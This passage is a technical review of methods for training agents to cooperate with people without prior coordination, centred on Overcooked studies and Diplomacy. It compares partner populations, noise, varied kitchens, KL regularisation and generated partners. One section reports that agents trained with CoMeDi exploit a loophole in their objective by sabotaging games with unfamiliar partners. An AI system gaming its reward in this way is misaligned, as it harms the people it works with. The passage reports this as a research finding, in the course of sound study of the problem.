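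| Test partner | All 96 copies | Finished agents only | All 96 copies, varied design | Finished agents only, varied design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test proxy (clone of people) | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents of varied skill and design | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the weaker copies, deliveries with the test proxy fall by more than half. The number of separate runs matters much less. With the copies from only four runs, twelve partners in all, the agent delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, and 28 more runs added only 2.2 soups. So most of the benefit came from partners that play badly, and comparatively little from experts with different habits.

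As the bottom row shows, the agent still delivered 8.6 soups with an untrained partner, which contributes almost nothing. That is about four fifths of what it delivered with the proxy. A large part of its skill seems to be the ability to keep cooking while someone else is in the way, which is useful with a beginner but is a modest kind of coordination.

### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with a different kind of agent in each of the four. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Because each person played with every kind of agent, rather than only one kind as in Carroll and colleagues' study, differences in skill between people largely cancelled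 out. Participants earned a fixed payment plus ten cents per soup. Their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups in 20 games, or a little over three per game.

People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any rival (p < .001 in every case). The gap was widest for the self-play agent (t(1707) = 12.3) and about equal for the population-play agent (8.2) and the clone-trained agent (7.8). The version that had trained only with finished experts did far worse (t(797) = 14.4), so training with weaker copies helped with people, as the proxy results had predicted. The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, as it had in Carroll and colleagues' study.

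Participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to self-play (p < .001), to population play (p = .011) and to the clone-trained agent (p = .047). The last p-value is not corrected for the four comparisons the researchers made. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons, would require a p below .0125. There is therefore strong evidence that people scored more with this agent than with the clone-trained one, but only slight evidence that they liked it more.

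One result favours human data. People delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the population-play agent, but they clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003), so something about its behaviour pleased them without raising the score.

The researchers also measured how evenly players used the pots in kitchens with two. The score is the difference between each pot's share of uses, so 0 means equal use and 1 means that a player used only one pot. People scored 0.14 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 0.11, which means that it used its preferred pot 55.5 per cent of the time. Every other agent strongly favoured one pot. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents also did this, and the preference probably explains part of the difference in deliveries.

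In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more often than the other agents, in about 35 per cent of steps, which suggests that people blocked its way less often. People rarely moved, and one participant said that some partners seemed to know how to get round them while others were stuck until the participant stepped aside. These exploratory analyses suggest likely causes but did not test them.

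### One clone against ninety-six partners

The two agents in this comparison differ in more than whether their partners came from human data. One trained with 96 partners and the other with a single clone, which was itself trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 steps in each of the five kitchens and split the recordings between the training proxy and the test proxy. (They give the total as 60,000 steps rather than 30,000, apparently because two players act at every step.) That left the training proxy with the equivalent of two and a half games per kitchen, or about ten minutes of play at five steps a second. Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen to split.

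The comparison favoured the clone-trained agent in one respect, because the test proxy came from the same set of recordings as that agent's training partner. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still did better with the proxy. The researchers also report that their clones played about as well as those of Carroll and colleagues, so the clone-trained agent was a reasonable rival by the standards of 2021. But it does not show how much a designer could do with recordings, and it may have been weaker than Carroll and colleagues' clone-trained agent, which used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages. The newer agent was among those that used only one.

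The study shows that a varied population beat one weak clone. To learn whether humanlike partners add anything, an experiment would have to hold variety constant, for instance by comparing a population of clones with an equally varied population of artificial agents, and then test both with people. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining diverse partners with humanlike ones might produce better assistants than either alone, and they name Knott and colleagues' population of 20 clones as worth testing with people.

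The study also supports the suspicion that Carroll and colleagues' population of three was too small for a fair comparison with the clone-trained agent. Strouse and colleagues' population-play agents, which each trained with 31 others, matched the clone-trained agent in deliveries with people.

Their other caveat is that the reward may leave out something people want. Every partner in the population is a self-play agent, or an unfinished version of one, trained to deliver soup, so adding more seeds and copies will not produce a partner with a goal that the reward omits. Strouse and colleagues accept that their method, like any method without human data, may produce poor partners in that case. Their study could not show this problem because it paid people for each soup delivered, which gave them the same goal as the agents.

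*Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration* (Ordonez Cardenas, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports an attempt to reproduce the method with a simplified version on a smaller scale. The effect was in the same direction as in the original but weaker. With a human proxy, the agent did slightly better on average than agents from self-play and population training, but its performance varied a lot between random seeds. The small scale may explain why the advantage was small, in which case the method's success depends on a good deal of computing.

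### Producing variety on purpose

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety of its partners' conventions to chance. If the partners from every seed happen to move clockwise, the agent never trains with one that moves anticlockwise. Later methods reward diversity in the partner population.

One of them, from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an action is. Write π̄ for the average of the n partners' action probabilities in a situation. At every step, the population earns the game's reward plus λH(π̄), where H is entropy and the weight λ sets how much variety is worth in points. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

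H(π̄) = (1/n) Σ H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ).

The sum is large when each partner is erratic, and the last term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is large when the partners differ from one another. A population can therefore earn the bonus in either way or through a mix of both.

Neither part guarantees a difference that matters to a teammate. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two teams that divide the cooking identically but walk different routes. Their actions differ at step after step, so a measure based on actions counts them as very different, yet a cook from one team could join the other without any loss. Sarkar and colleagues' method, called CoMeDi, measures difference by how badly conventions go together. It adds conventions one at a time, and each new convention π is trained to make

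J(π, π) − α · max J(π, π*)

as large as possible, where π* ranges over the conventions already found and α is a weight. The new convention should score well with itself and badly even with the earlier convention that suits it best. If it scored well with one of those, it would add nothing.

Agents learn to exploit a loophole in this objective. For example, a cook can start the game by putting a plate in a strange place, where a partner from its own team will pick it up. If nobody does, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and sabotages the game, because its training rewards low scores with strangers. Two such teams may cook in the same way and still count as different. They also make bad training partners, because people do not usually sabotage a game when their partner leaves a plate where it is.

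Sarkar and colleagues close the loophole with a method called mixed-play. Each mixed-play training game begins with some moves taken from play with a teammate and some from play with a stranger. At a random moment, without notice, the game switches to ordinary self-play, and from then on the agent is rewarded for a high score. A cook that sees an unclaimed plate can no longer conclude that sabotage will be rewarded. In Overcooked games with people, an agent trained on the resulting conventions did significantly better than a self-play agent and an agent based on differences in actions. Sarkar and colleagues report that it also surpassed human-level performance.

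Even with a well-chosen population of training partners, an agent can maximize its average score by learning to work well with the easy partners and neglecting a few difficult ones. *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. The maximum-entropy method draws difficult partners more often. COLE (cooperative open-ended learning) looks for a best response to the latest population, taking into account which members fail to cooperate.

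*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) still trains its agents with a population built from saved copies, using 12 policies and three checkpoints of each. It also adds a running estimate of the partner's strategy. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that followed a different strategy, a version that could not revise its estimate kept using the old one, and its score dropped. People also change their approach during a game, so an agent trained with many kinds of partner still needs to detect when its current partner's strategy changes.

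### Random moves instead of a population

If bad partners provide most of the benefit, a population may be more trouble than it is worth. Yan and colleagues replaced it with noise. Their method, E3T, is self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random:

partner = ε · random policy + (1 − ε) · copy of the agent.

At each step, the training partner in E3T chooses an action at random with probability ε and otherwise does what the agent would do in its place. The random moves add variety to the competence the partner copies from the agent. E3T also has a network that takes the partner's last five moves, predicts the next one and passes the prediction to the agent. Training took 1.9 hours for one kitchen, compared with 17.9 for the maximum-entropy method.

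With human proxies, E3T averaged 114.1 points over the five kitchens, the maximum-entropy agent 89.7, Fictitious Co-Play 71.7 and self-play 65.8. Fictitious Co-Play's lead over self-play is small, close to what Ordonez Cardenas found and much smaller than in the original study.

The best amount of noise depends on the partner and the kitchen. In Coordination Ring, the best ε was 0.5 with the human proxy and 0.3 with other artificial agents. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because the proxy often stands still, which leaves less to coordinate. In Forced Coordination, E3T did best with no noise. Neither cook can deliver a soup alone in that kitchen, so a partner that acts at random half the time probably gives the agent too few successes to learn from.

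Yan and colleagues prove that an agent trained with the noisy partner loses at most 4αε/(1 − γ)² in discounted reward when it later plays with the noiseless one, where α is the largest reward for a step and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 40,000αε. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100α, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 0.0025, and the support for using an ε of 0.5 is purely experimental.

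In a small test, twenty people played 600 rounds in all with E3T and the maximum-entropy agent, and E3T scored higher. The scores for the other methods came from earlier papers with different players, so only the comparison with the maximum-entropy agent is direct.

E3T nonetheless comes close to providing the control missing from Carroll and colleagues' study, a partner that makes many mistakes, none of them learned from people. E3T's success makes it more likely that the clone in that study helped mainly because it was unreliable. A direct test would pair the same people with E3T and with a clone-trained agent, which Yan and colleagues did not include.

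Work on Overcooked supports the same explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to training the kinds of states that an agent might reach with an unknown partner. They conclude that separately trained agents fail together in Overcooked largely because they have never seen such states, and only to a small extent because of harder coordination problems. They therefore consider the game unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, and built a new version in which partners have to work out a protocol as they play.

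This supports the case against human data by explaining why crude variety, even random moves, works so well in these kitchens. But it means that success there is weak evidence of success in tasks where an agent can have seen every state and still not know which convention its partner follows. The explanation may also be incomplete for human partners, since a wider range of starting states did not raise the rewards of Knott and colleagues' agents.

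### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

A designer can also vary the task, as Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, where the agent trains only with copies of itself but rarely trains in the same kitchen twice.

A program generates the kitchens. It takes only the walls of one of the five standard layouts and places pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random, making sure the cooks can reach what they need. It then adds some extra objects and sometimes rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. There are about 10¹⁷ possible kitchens. The five standard kitchens are held out for testing, but the agent has already trained on their floor plans, so only the arrangement of the objects is new to it.

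The reasoning is that an agent trained in a single kitchen can get by with rules such as "go to the third square from the left and interact". These rules differ between training runs, so they clash when agents from different runs play together. When the objects move from game to game, such rules stop working, and the agent has to respond to where the pots and its partner are. Two agents that learn to do this have more in common than two that memorised different routes. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found that one ordinary self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise. The two struggled together, but an agent trained across kitchens could work with either.

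The first test of the idea was a simple grid game in which two players score by standing on different goal squares. Self-play agents that had always trained with the same squares failed when paired with partners they had not trained with. Agents that had trained with shifting squares reached 0.931 of the possible score with new partners on an arrangement they had never seen, compared with 0.955 for a player that responded perfectly. The agents needed memory to do this, since versions without it could not earn a positive score.

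In Overcooked, the cross-kitchen agents also did better with one another than agents trained in a single kitchen by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, even though all had trained for three billion steps and the single-kitchen agents were tested in the kitchen they had trained in. On 100 newly generated kitchens, the agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. They scored significantly more with the cross-kitchen agent than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), but less than with E3T. However, they rated cross-kitchen agents above E3T on seven questions about qualities such as adaptability, frustration and enjoyment. The significant lead over E3T in these ratings (p < .01) was for a version that had trained for a further 100 million steps in the test kitchen, so the kitchen was no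 longer new to it.

Jha and colleagues attribute the split between scores and ratings to how the agents behaved around people. The cross-kitchen agent collided with people less than any other agent did and readily got out of their way. Such an agent is pleasant to work with, but following a person's poor plan lowers the score. Strouse and colleagues' participants had also preferred one agent to another that scored just as well, so a designer who picks agents by score alone may not pick the ones that people want to work with.

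The study compares only agents trained without human data. But it shows that self-play can produce an acceptable partner for people if the task varies enough, which few would have concluded from the 2019 results.

Adding noisy partners to the varied kitchens did not help. When Jha and colleagues trained E3T across kitchens, it averaged 28 with separately trained copies in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for the plain cross-kitchen agent. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training because the agent has to handle a new kitchen and a noisy partner at the same time.

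### Changing both

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that combining varied partners with varied environments worked. The method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, follows the two stages of Fictitious Co-Play but runs both across generated kitchens. Six agents first train by self-play, each on many kitchens, and a copy of each is frozen early, midway and late in training, giving 18 partners. A new agent then trains with these partners, again across many kitchens. It must also predict the next state of the game from its own action and what it has seen so far, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner. When the researchers removed this task, the agents coordinated less well with one another.

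The first test was a foraging game in which two players must go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. The goals move from game to game, so by Jha and colleagues' reasoning, plain cross-environment self-play should have been enough. It was enough when the goal positions were new but the partner was familiar. With an unfamiliar partner the score dropped, and when the positions were also new, it was about half that of the combined method.

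Separate conventions had therefore formed even though the task kept changing, and the researchers found them in Overcooked as well. When agents trained across kitchens hold an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some prefer to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others prefer to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. This qualifies Jha and colleagues' conclusion. Varied kitchens remove conventions that depend on where a particular pot stands, but "keep going clockwise" makes sense in any kitchen with a loop, and the variation doesn't favour either direction. The combined method makes use of this, because an agent can learn to follow either direction by training with partners that disagree about it.

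The trained agent seems to form an estimate of its partner. A simple classifier could identify the partner as an early, middle or late copy from the agent's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also played differently depending on its partner's skill. At one point in Coordination Ring, a nearer pot needs two more onions and a further pot needs one. The agent puts its onion in the nearer pot if its partner is skilled, leaving the partner to bring the next, but goes to the further pot and completes a soup if the partner is weak. When people played with the agent, the classifier's output loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported, although no person had taken part in the training.

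In the final test, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents. They scored significantly higher with the combined method than with the rest, which included Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy method, CoMeDi and Jha and colleagues' agent. They also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less often.

The winning method's partners disagreed with one another less than those of three other methods, so the amount of disagreement cannot explain the win. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the five kitchens, was 0.299, compared with 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.336 for the maximum-entropy method and 0.429 for CoMeDi. The methods also differ in other ways, above all in the range of kitchens, so disagreement may still help, but a designer cannot expect better results with people just by maximizing it.

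The six agents did not include any trained on human data, or E3T, which had earned people more points than plain cross-kitchen training in Jha and colleagues' study. The second study also took its kitchen generator and survey questions from the first, and two researchers worked on both. Both studies tested people in the same two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, where much of the difficulty is choosing which way to go round. People have not yet tried either method in Forced Coordination, where noisy partners had already proved a hindrance.

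## The case for a little human data, or for assumptions about people

There are options between training an agent with clones and using no human data at all. Some researchers rely mainly on reinforcement learning to find strategies that score well, and use recordings of people's habits only to keep the agent, or its training partners, close to human play. Others make no recordings and instead build what they already know about people, such as how fast they react, into artificial partners.

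### A penalty for departing from human play

The best-tested way to keep an agent close to human play is KL regularisation, which penalises the agent for departing from a clone's action probabilities. It works in planning as well as in self-play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied it to chess, Go, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy.

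In a given situation, let h(a) be the probability that a person would take action a, as estimated by the clone, and let v(a) be the reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to make

Σ π(a) v(a) − L · KL(π ‖ h)

as large as possible. The first term is the expected value. In the second, KL(π ‖ h) = Σ π(a) log[ π(a) / h(a) ], and L sets how much extra reward the agent needs to justify a given departure from human play. (Dizdarević and colleagues put the two policies in the opposite order when they made their Hanabi proxies. Jacob and colleagues found the exact form of the penalty unimportant for their own purposes.)

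The best probabilities are

π*(a) = h(a) exp(v(a)/L) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes L log Z − L · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by making the second term zero, which means choosing π = π*.

Suppose people go left 90 per cent of the time, although going right is worth slightly more (1.1 rather than 1.0). The agent's odds of going left are 9 × exp(−0.1/L) to 1. At L = 1 it goes left about 89 per cent of the time, almost as often as people do. At L = 0.1 it goes left about 77 per cent of the time, and at L = 0.01 only about once in 2,450 times. It is equally likely to go left or right when L is about 0.046.

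If left and right are worth the same, the exponentials cancel and the agent goes left 90 per cent of the time whatever L is. The agent therefore follows the recordings when the reward barely distinguishes between actions, and the reward when much is at stake. Separately trained agents adopt clashing conventions exactly where actions are about equally good, which is why a little information about people might help a lot.

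When two players have to coordinate, the value of an action also depends on the partner, and the size of L matters more. Suppose two players score 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, and people keep left 90 per cent of the time. An agent in self-play faces a copy of itself, so the value of keeping left equals the copy's probability of keeping left. At L = 1, self-play ends with both keeping left about 96 per cent of the time, wherever it starts. At L = 0.1, both end up keeping left if they start from human play. But if both start out keeping right, they continue to keep right, because an agent that switched alone would lose more reward than it gained from a smaller penalty. A weak penalty preserves a human convention that the agent already follows, but may not lead the agent to adopt it.

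Jacob and colleagues first tested the penalty in chess and Go. Both games are purely competitive, so these tests show only whether play can be humanlike and strong at once. Clones of strong players are usually weaker than the players they imitate, probably because strong players look ahead and clones don't. When the researchers added a search that stayed close to the clone, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent in Go. With some settings, the search both predicted human moves better than the clone and beat it in more than 90 per cent of games.

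Each chess clone in these tests learned from roughly ten million games, and the Go clone learned from 73,000 professional games. The results show that an agent can improve on human play while staying close to it, but they do not show that a small number of recordings is enough.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to another player, but the support works only if it matches the move exactly. Players therefore need allies and have to guess what those allies will do. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they communicate only through their moves.

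The game is only partly cooperative. At most one player can win, and in these studies the players in a draw share a single point in proportion to the squares of their supply-centre counts. One player's gain is therefore always a loss for the others. The average score is one seventh of a point, or about 14.3 per cent.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, which involves no cooperation, DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 87 per cent (78 per cent after a correction for luck). It had no such success in the seven-player game, where a single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, scored 11.0 per cent. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 per cent. Two DORAs trained with different random seeds also played badly together,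 each scoring 3 to 8 per cent among six copies of the other. Self-play had apparently led each of them to a different way of playing, as it had with the Hanabi agents of Hu and colleagues.

Jacob and colleagues then added the KL penalty to an agent that searches one turn ahead. At L = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At L = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than the same search without a penalty and predicted people's orders better. This second comparison understates the role of human data, because even the search without a penalty used networks trained on human games to suggest moves and judge positions.

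Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined the penalty with DORA's self-play training. Each simulated player draws its L at random from a small set. A player with a high L stays close to human habits, while one with a low L mainly pursues reward. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the other players might have a high or a low L, but plays with a low L itself, since the others don't know which it has. Diplodocus-Low was trained with L values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

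Making the other players' L very large and setting the agent's own L to zero turns the others into clones and makes the agent a best response to them. This is Carroll and colleagues' method, and Bakhtin and colleagues used it to train a rival agent called BRBot. Another rival, DNVI, started from a clone and learned by ordinary self-play without a penalty.

The researchers tested the agents first in a mixed population of artificial players and then in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each tournament game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was.

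| Agent | Human data in training | Score among artificial agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – |
| BRBot | Clones as the other players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, small minimum L | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, larger minimum L | 28% | 27% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, counting the agents, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo, a rating that accounts for the strength of opponents. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd. The scores among people have standard errors of three or four points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this is too imprecise to show that Diplodocus outplays the best people, or even that it clearly outplays BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is more certain, at about 14 points with a standard error of 5. Still, DORA,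 the agent trained without human data, scored 13 per cent among people, which is close to average.

DNVI's low score is informative because its method, starting from a clone and then training by self-play, is an obvious one to try. Without a penalty, the agent drifted from human play during training and became worse at predicting people's moves. The penalty prevented most of this drift.

BRBot's weakness supports the critics of training with clones. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that people are less likely than a clone to make very bad moves, so a best response to the clone relies on blunders that people seldom make. Diplodocus trained with simulated players that combined the clone's behavior with planning, so they blundered less. Laidlaw and colleagues also got their best assistants from human models that combined cloning with planning, and their building task was fully cooperative.

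A good score in Diplomacy can come from working well with allies or from outmanoeuvring everyone else. The opinions of three expert players are more direct evidence of cooperation. They judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Three people is a very small sample, but their answers suggest that Diplodocus succeeded partly by cooperating well.

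### Driving

Driving is also only partly cooperative, since drivers have different destinations but all want to avoid crashing. Much of it depends on convention, such as who gives way when a road narrows. Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the KL penalty to driving in 2024, and Dizdarević and colleagues cite their work as showing that the penalty produces policies compatible with people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported a contrary result in 2025. They trained a driving policy entirely by self-play, without human data, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, and reported that it outperformed earlier methods in recorded traffic scenes. Perhaps road layouts and the need to avoid collisions leave drivers with fewer choices than Diplomacy players have, so a policy can learn most of what it needs from a very large amount of self-play. However, both teams tested their policies in simulation,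 so neither result shows how people would respond to such a car.

### Generating partners from a model

The KL penalty acts on the agent, but a designer can also use a small set of recordings to improve the agent's training partners, without relying on a single clone. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that trains a model to generate new partners.

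The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recorded game into a code of 16 numbers, meant to capture a player's style and skill. The decoder predicts the player's next action from this code and what the player has seen and done so far. Training improves these predictions while keeping the codes close to a standard bell curve, so a code drawn at random from that curve should produce a plausible player, possibly one who falls between two players in the recordings. For each of the agent's training games, the researchers draw a new code, and the decoder uses it to play as the agent's partner.

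The recordings can come from artificial agents, people or both. Liang and colleagues had 100,000 games between artificial agents for each simulated dataset, but only 15 long human games in Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones in a new kitchen, about an hour of play in each kitchen at five steps a second. Because so few games may not be enough to train a model from scratch, they also tried training one on the artificial agents' games first. They then adjusted the decoder using the human games, encoded those games, and drew new partners from a bell curve centred on the average human code. Most of the information about how to cook therefore came from artificial agents, and the human games moved the partners towards human styles.

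Eighty people played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in Counter Circuit and in the new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, and a player who adds the wrong one can spoil the soup. The table shows the average scores for seven of the agents.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
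| Partners generated from that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Partners generated from that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from the maximum-entropy population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Adding human games to the model of the maximum-entropy population raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and by 4.8 in the new kitchen. Liang and colleagues report no significance test. Based on their standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is about 2.8 times its standard error and the gain in the new kitchen about 1.2 times, so the first is probably real and the second may be due to chance.

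An appendix gives results from an earlier version of the evaluation, which the researchers label outdated. There, adding human data to a model of a Fictitious Co-Play population raised the score from 77.8 to 82.8 in Counter Circuit and from 74.4 to 103.8 in the new kitchen. Human data again helped in both kitchens, but this time it helped more in the new one. When the researchers used the recordings to adjust the encoder as well as the decoder, however, the score in the new kitchen fell to 34.1. They attribute this to the small number of recordings, which a fully adjusted model can easily overfit. A little human data can help, but a designer has to limit how much of the model it changes.

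Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play worked better with people than a clone did, but here the clone-trained agent beat it by a wide margin in both kitchens. However, the Fictitious Co-Play population here had 24 members instead of 96, and the clone learned from about an hour of play per kitchen instead of about ten minutes. The maximum-entropy population did better than the clone in Counter Circuit but worse in the new kitchen, where cooks must agree on a recipe as well as a route. Recordings may be more valuable when a task depends more on convention, although two kitchens are too few to establish this.

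In the new kitchen, the agent trained with both kinds of data did not significantly outscore the clone-trained agent (p = .426). The paper's text says the agent trained with both led its strongest rivals by 60 per cent in Counter Circuit and 43 per cent in the new kitchen, but the paper's table of scores gives leads of only 20 and 9 per cent.

Generating partners helped more reliably than adding human data, but it cannot make up for a strategy missing from the original games. Liang and colleagues also modelled a population made with CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method. In the new kitchen, this population never learned to use tomatoes because its training did not favour having both onion cooks and tomato cooks. The agent trained with generated partners didn't learn to use tomatoes either, and scored 34.7.

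### Identifying the partner during play

An agent trained with generated partners has to work out what kind of partner it is playing with. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, a method that gives the agent an explicit estimate of its partner's style. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* is a shorter version of the same work.

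Like GAMMA, TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder on games between artificial agents. It then groups the resulting codes into clusters and treats each cluster as a type of partner. For each training game, it picks a cluster and generates a partner from it. The agent being trained receives the cluster's label, which shifts the probabilities of its actions, so it can learn a separate response to each type.

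With a new partner there is no label, and the agent has to infer one. It gives each of the K clusters a weight w and updates the weights after every move a by the partner, in two steps:

w(c) ← w(c) · p(a | c)^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w(c) ← (1 − α) w(c) + α/K

Here p(a | c) is the probability of the move according to cluster c, and η sets how quickly the agent learns. The first step resembles Bayes' rule. The second takes a small share of the total weight and divides it equally among the clusters, which keeps any cluster's weight from falling close to zero. The agent then responds to the cluster with the largest weight.

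Suppose there are two clusters, and every move is twice as likely under the partner's true style as under the other. With the first step alone and η = 1, the odds after 30 moves are about a billion to one. If the partner then changes style, the agent needs more than 30 more moves to switch its estimate to the new style. With the second step added and α = 0.05, the odds never rise much above 20 to 1, and the agent switches after four moves. This is why TALENTS recovered when the researchers switched its partner halfway through a game, while the version without the second step did not.

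The researchers recruited 119 people to play three four-minute games each in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. They assigned each person to one of three kitchens, to play there with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with a population. Team scores differed significantly between the agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and teams with TALENTS scored higher than teams with either of the other two (p < .05). The degrees of freedom suggest that only about 86 people's scores remained after the researchers removed inactive players. People also rated TALENTS above the population-trained agent for fluency and trust, but the paper reports no significant advantage over GAMMA in the ratings.

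All three agents had trained without human data, and the comparison did not include the version of GAMMA that uses recordings. The study therefore shows the value of identifying a partner's style but not whether human recordings would have added anything. TALENTS does learn about its human partner from their moves during the game. This information requires no separate data collection and concerns the person the agent is working with. But the agent can use it only to choose among styles learned from artificial partners, and the researchers expect the agent to generalise only to people who behave somewhat like those partners.

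TALENTS was also weak in Forced Coordination. With artificial partners, it scored lower there than the agent trained directly with the population, for every population tested. The researchers suggest that many of the generated partners are poor cooks, and that in this kitchen a pair with one poor cook makes no soup, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Yan and colleagues had the same problem with noisy partners.

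### Partners with preferences of their own

A designer with no recordings can still make assumptions about how people differ from efficient artificial cooks. One such assumption is that people want something besides the score. Fictitious Co-Play leaves this out, because all its partners train to deliver soup. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, address this by giving partners hidden rewards. In a simple scheme of this kind, a partner maximizes

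shared reward + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where each f counts how often some event happens, such as picking up a plate, and each weight w says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The agent trained with these partners earns only the shared reward and cannot see the weights.

A cook with a hidden reward for washing dishes will keep washing them even when the team needs someone at the stove. Because this habit is consistent, unlike the errors of a partner that sometimes moves at random, an agent can learn to recognise it and take over the cooking.

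*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses 24 partners of this type as one of its training populations. To justify the choice, the paper cites Wang and colleagues, who found that such populations vary more like human teams than other artificial populations do. Yu, Gao and colleagues also reported higher scores with real people. These results support the general approach, but neither shows that people hold the preferences in the population, because the designer still chooses which events to reward. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that choosing events this way builds the designer's biases into the partners and pushes them into artificial niches.

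### Partners who are roughly rational

A more general assumption is that people mostly choose good actions and choose worse ones less often. The usual form of this assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to exp(v(a)/L), where L measures how noisy the person is. The KL formula reduces to this rule when every action is equally likely under h.

This rule cannot describe the people in the earlier example, who go left 90 per cent of the time although right is worth 1.1 and left only 1.0. At L = 0.1 the rule predicts that they go left 27 per cent of the time, and the prediction stays below 50 per cent for any positive L. The rule cannot distinguish people with a habit that slightly lowers their reward from people who make occasional mistakes.

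*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) applies the rule to whole policies instead of single actions. Suppose there are only two policies, "always left" and "always right", and the rule gives them probabilities of 27 and 73 per cent. When a person goes left once, Bayes' rule shows that they follow the first policy, and the model predicts every later move correctly. A model that applies the rule separately to each action would still put the chance of going left at 27 per cent after a hundred lefts. The real method considers far more policies and narrows them down more slowly, but it can learn a person's habits during a single game in the same way.

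The paper checked this assumption against people, and the method predicted their actions about as well as imitation did. The approach should work best for habits that lose little reward. A policy that gives up a lot of reward starts with a very low probability, so the model needs more evidence to identify it. This might make it hard to identify the behaviour of the people in Knott and colleagues' recordings, who spent much of the game standing still.

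### Partners with human reaction times

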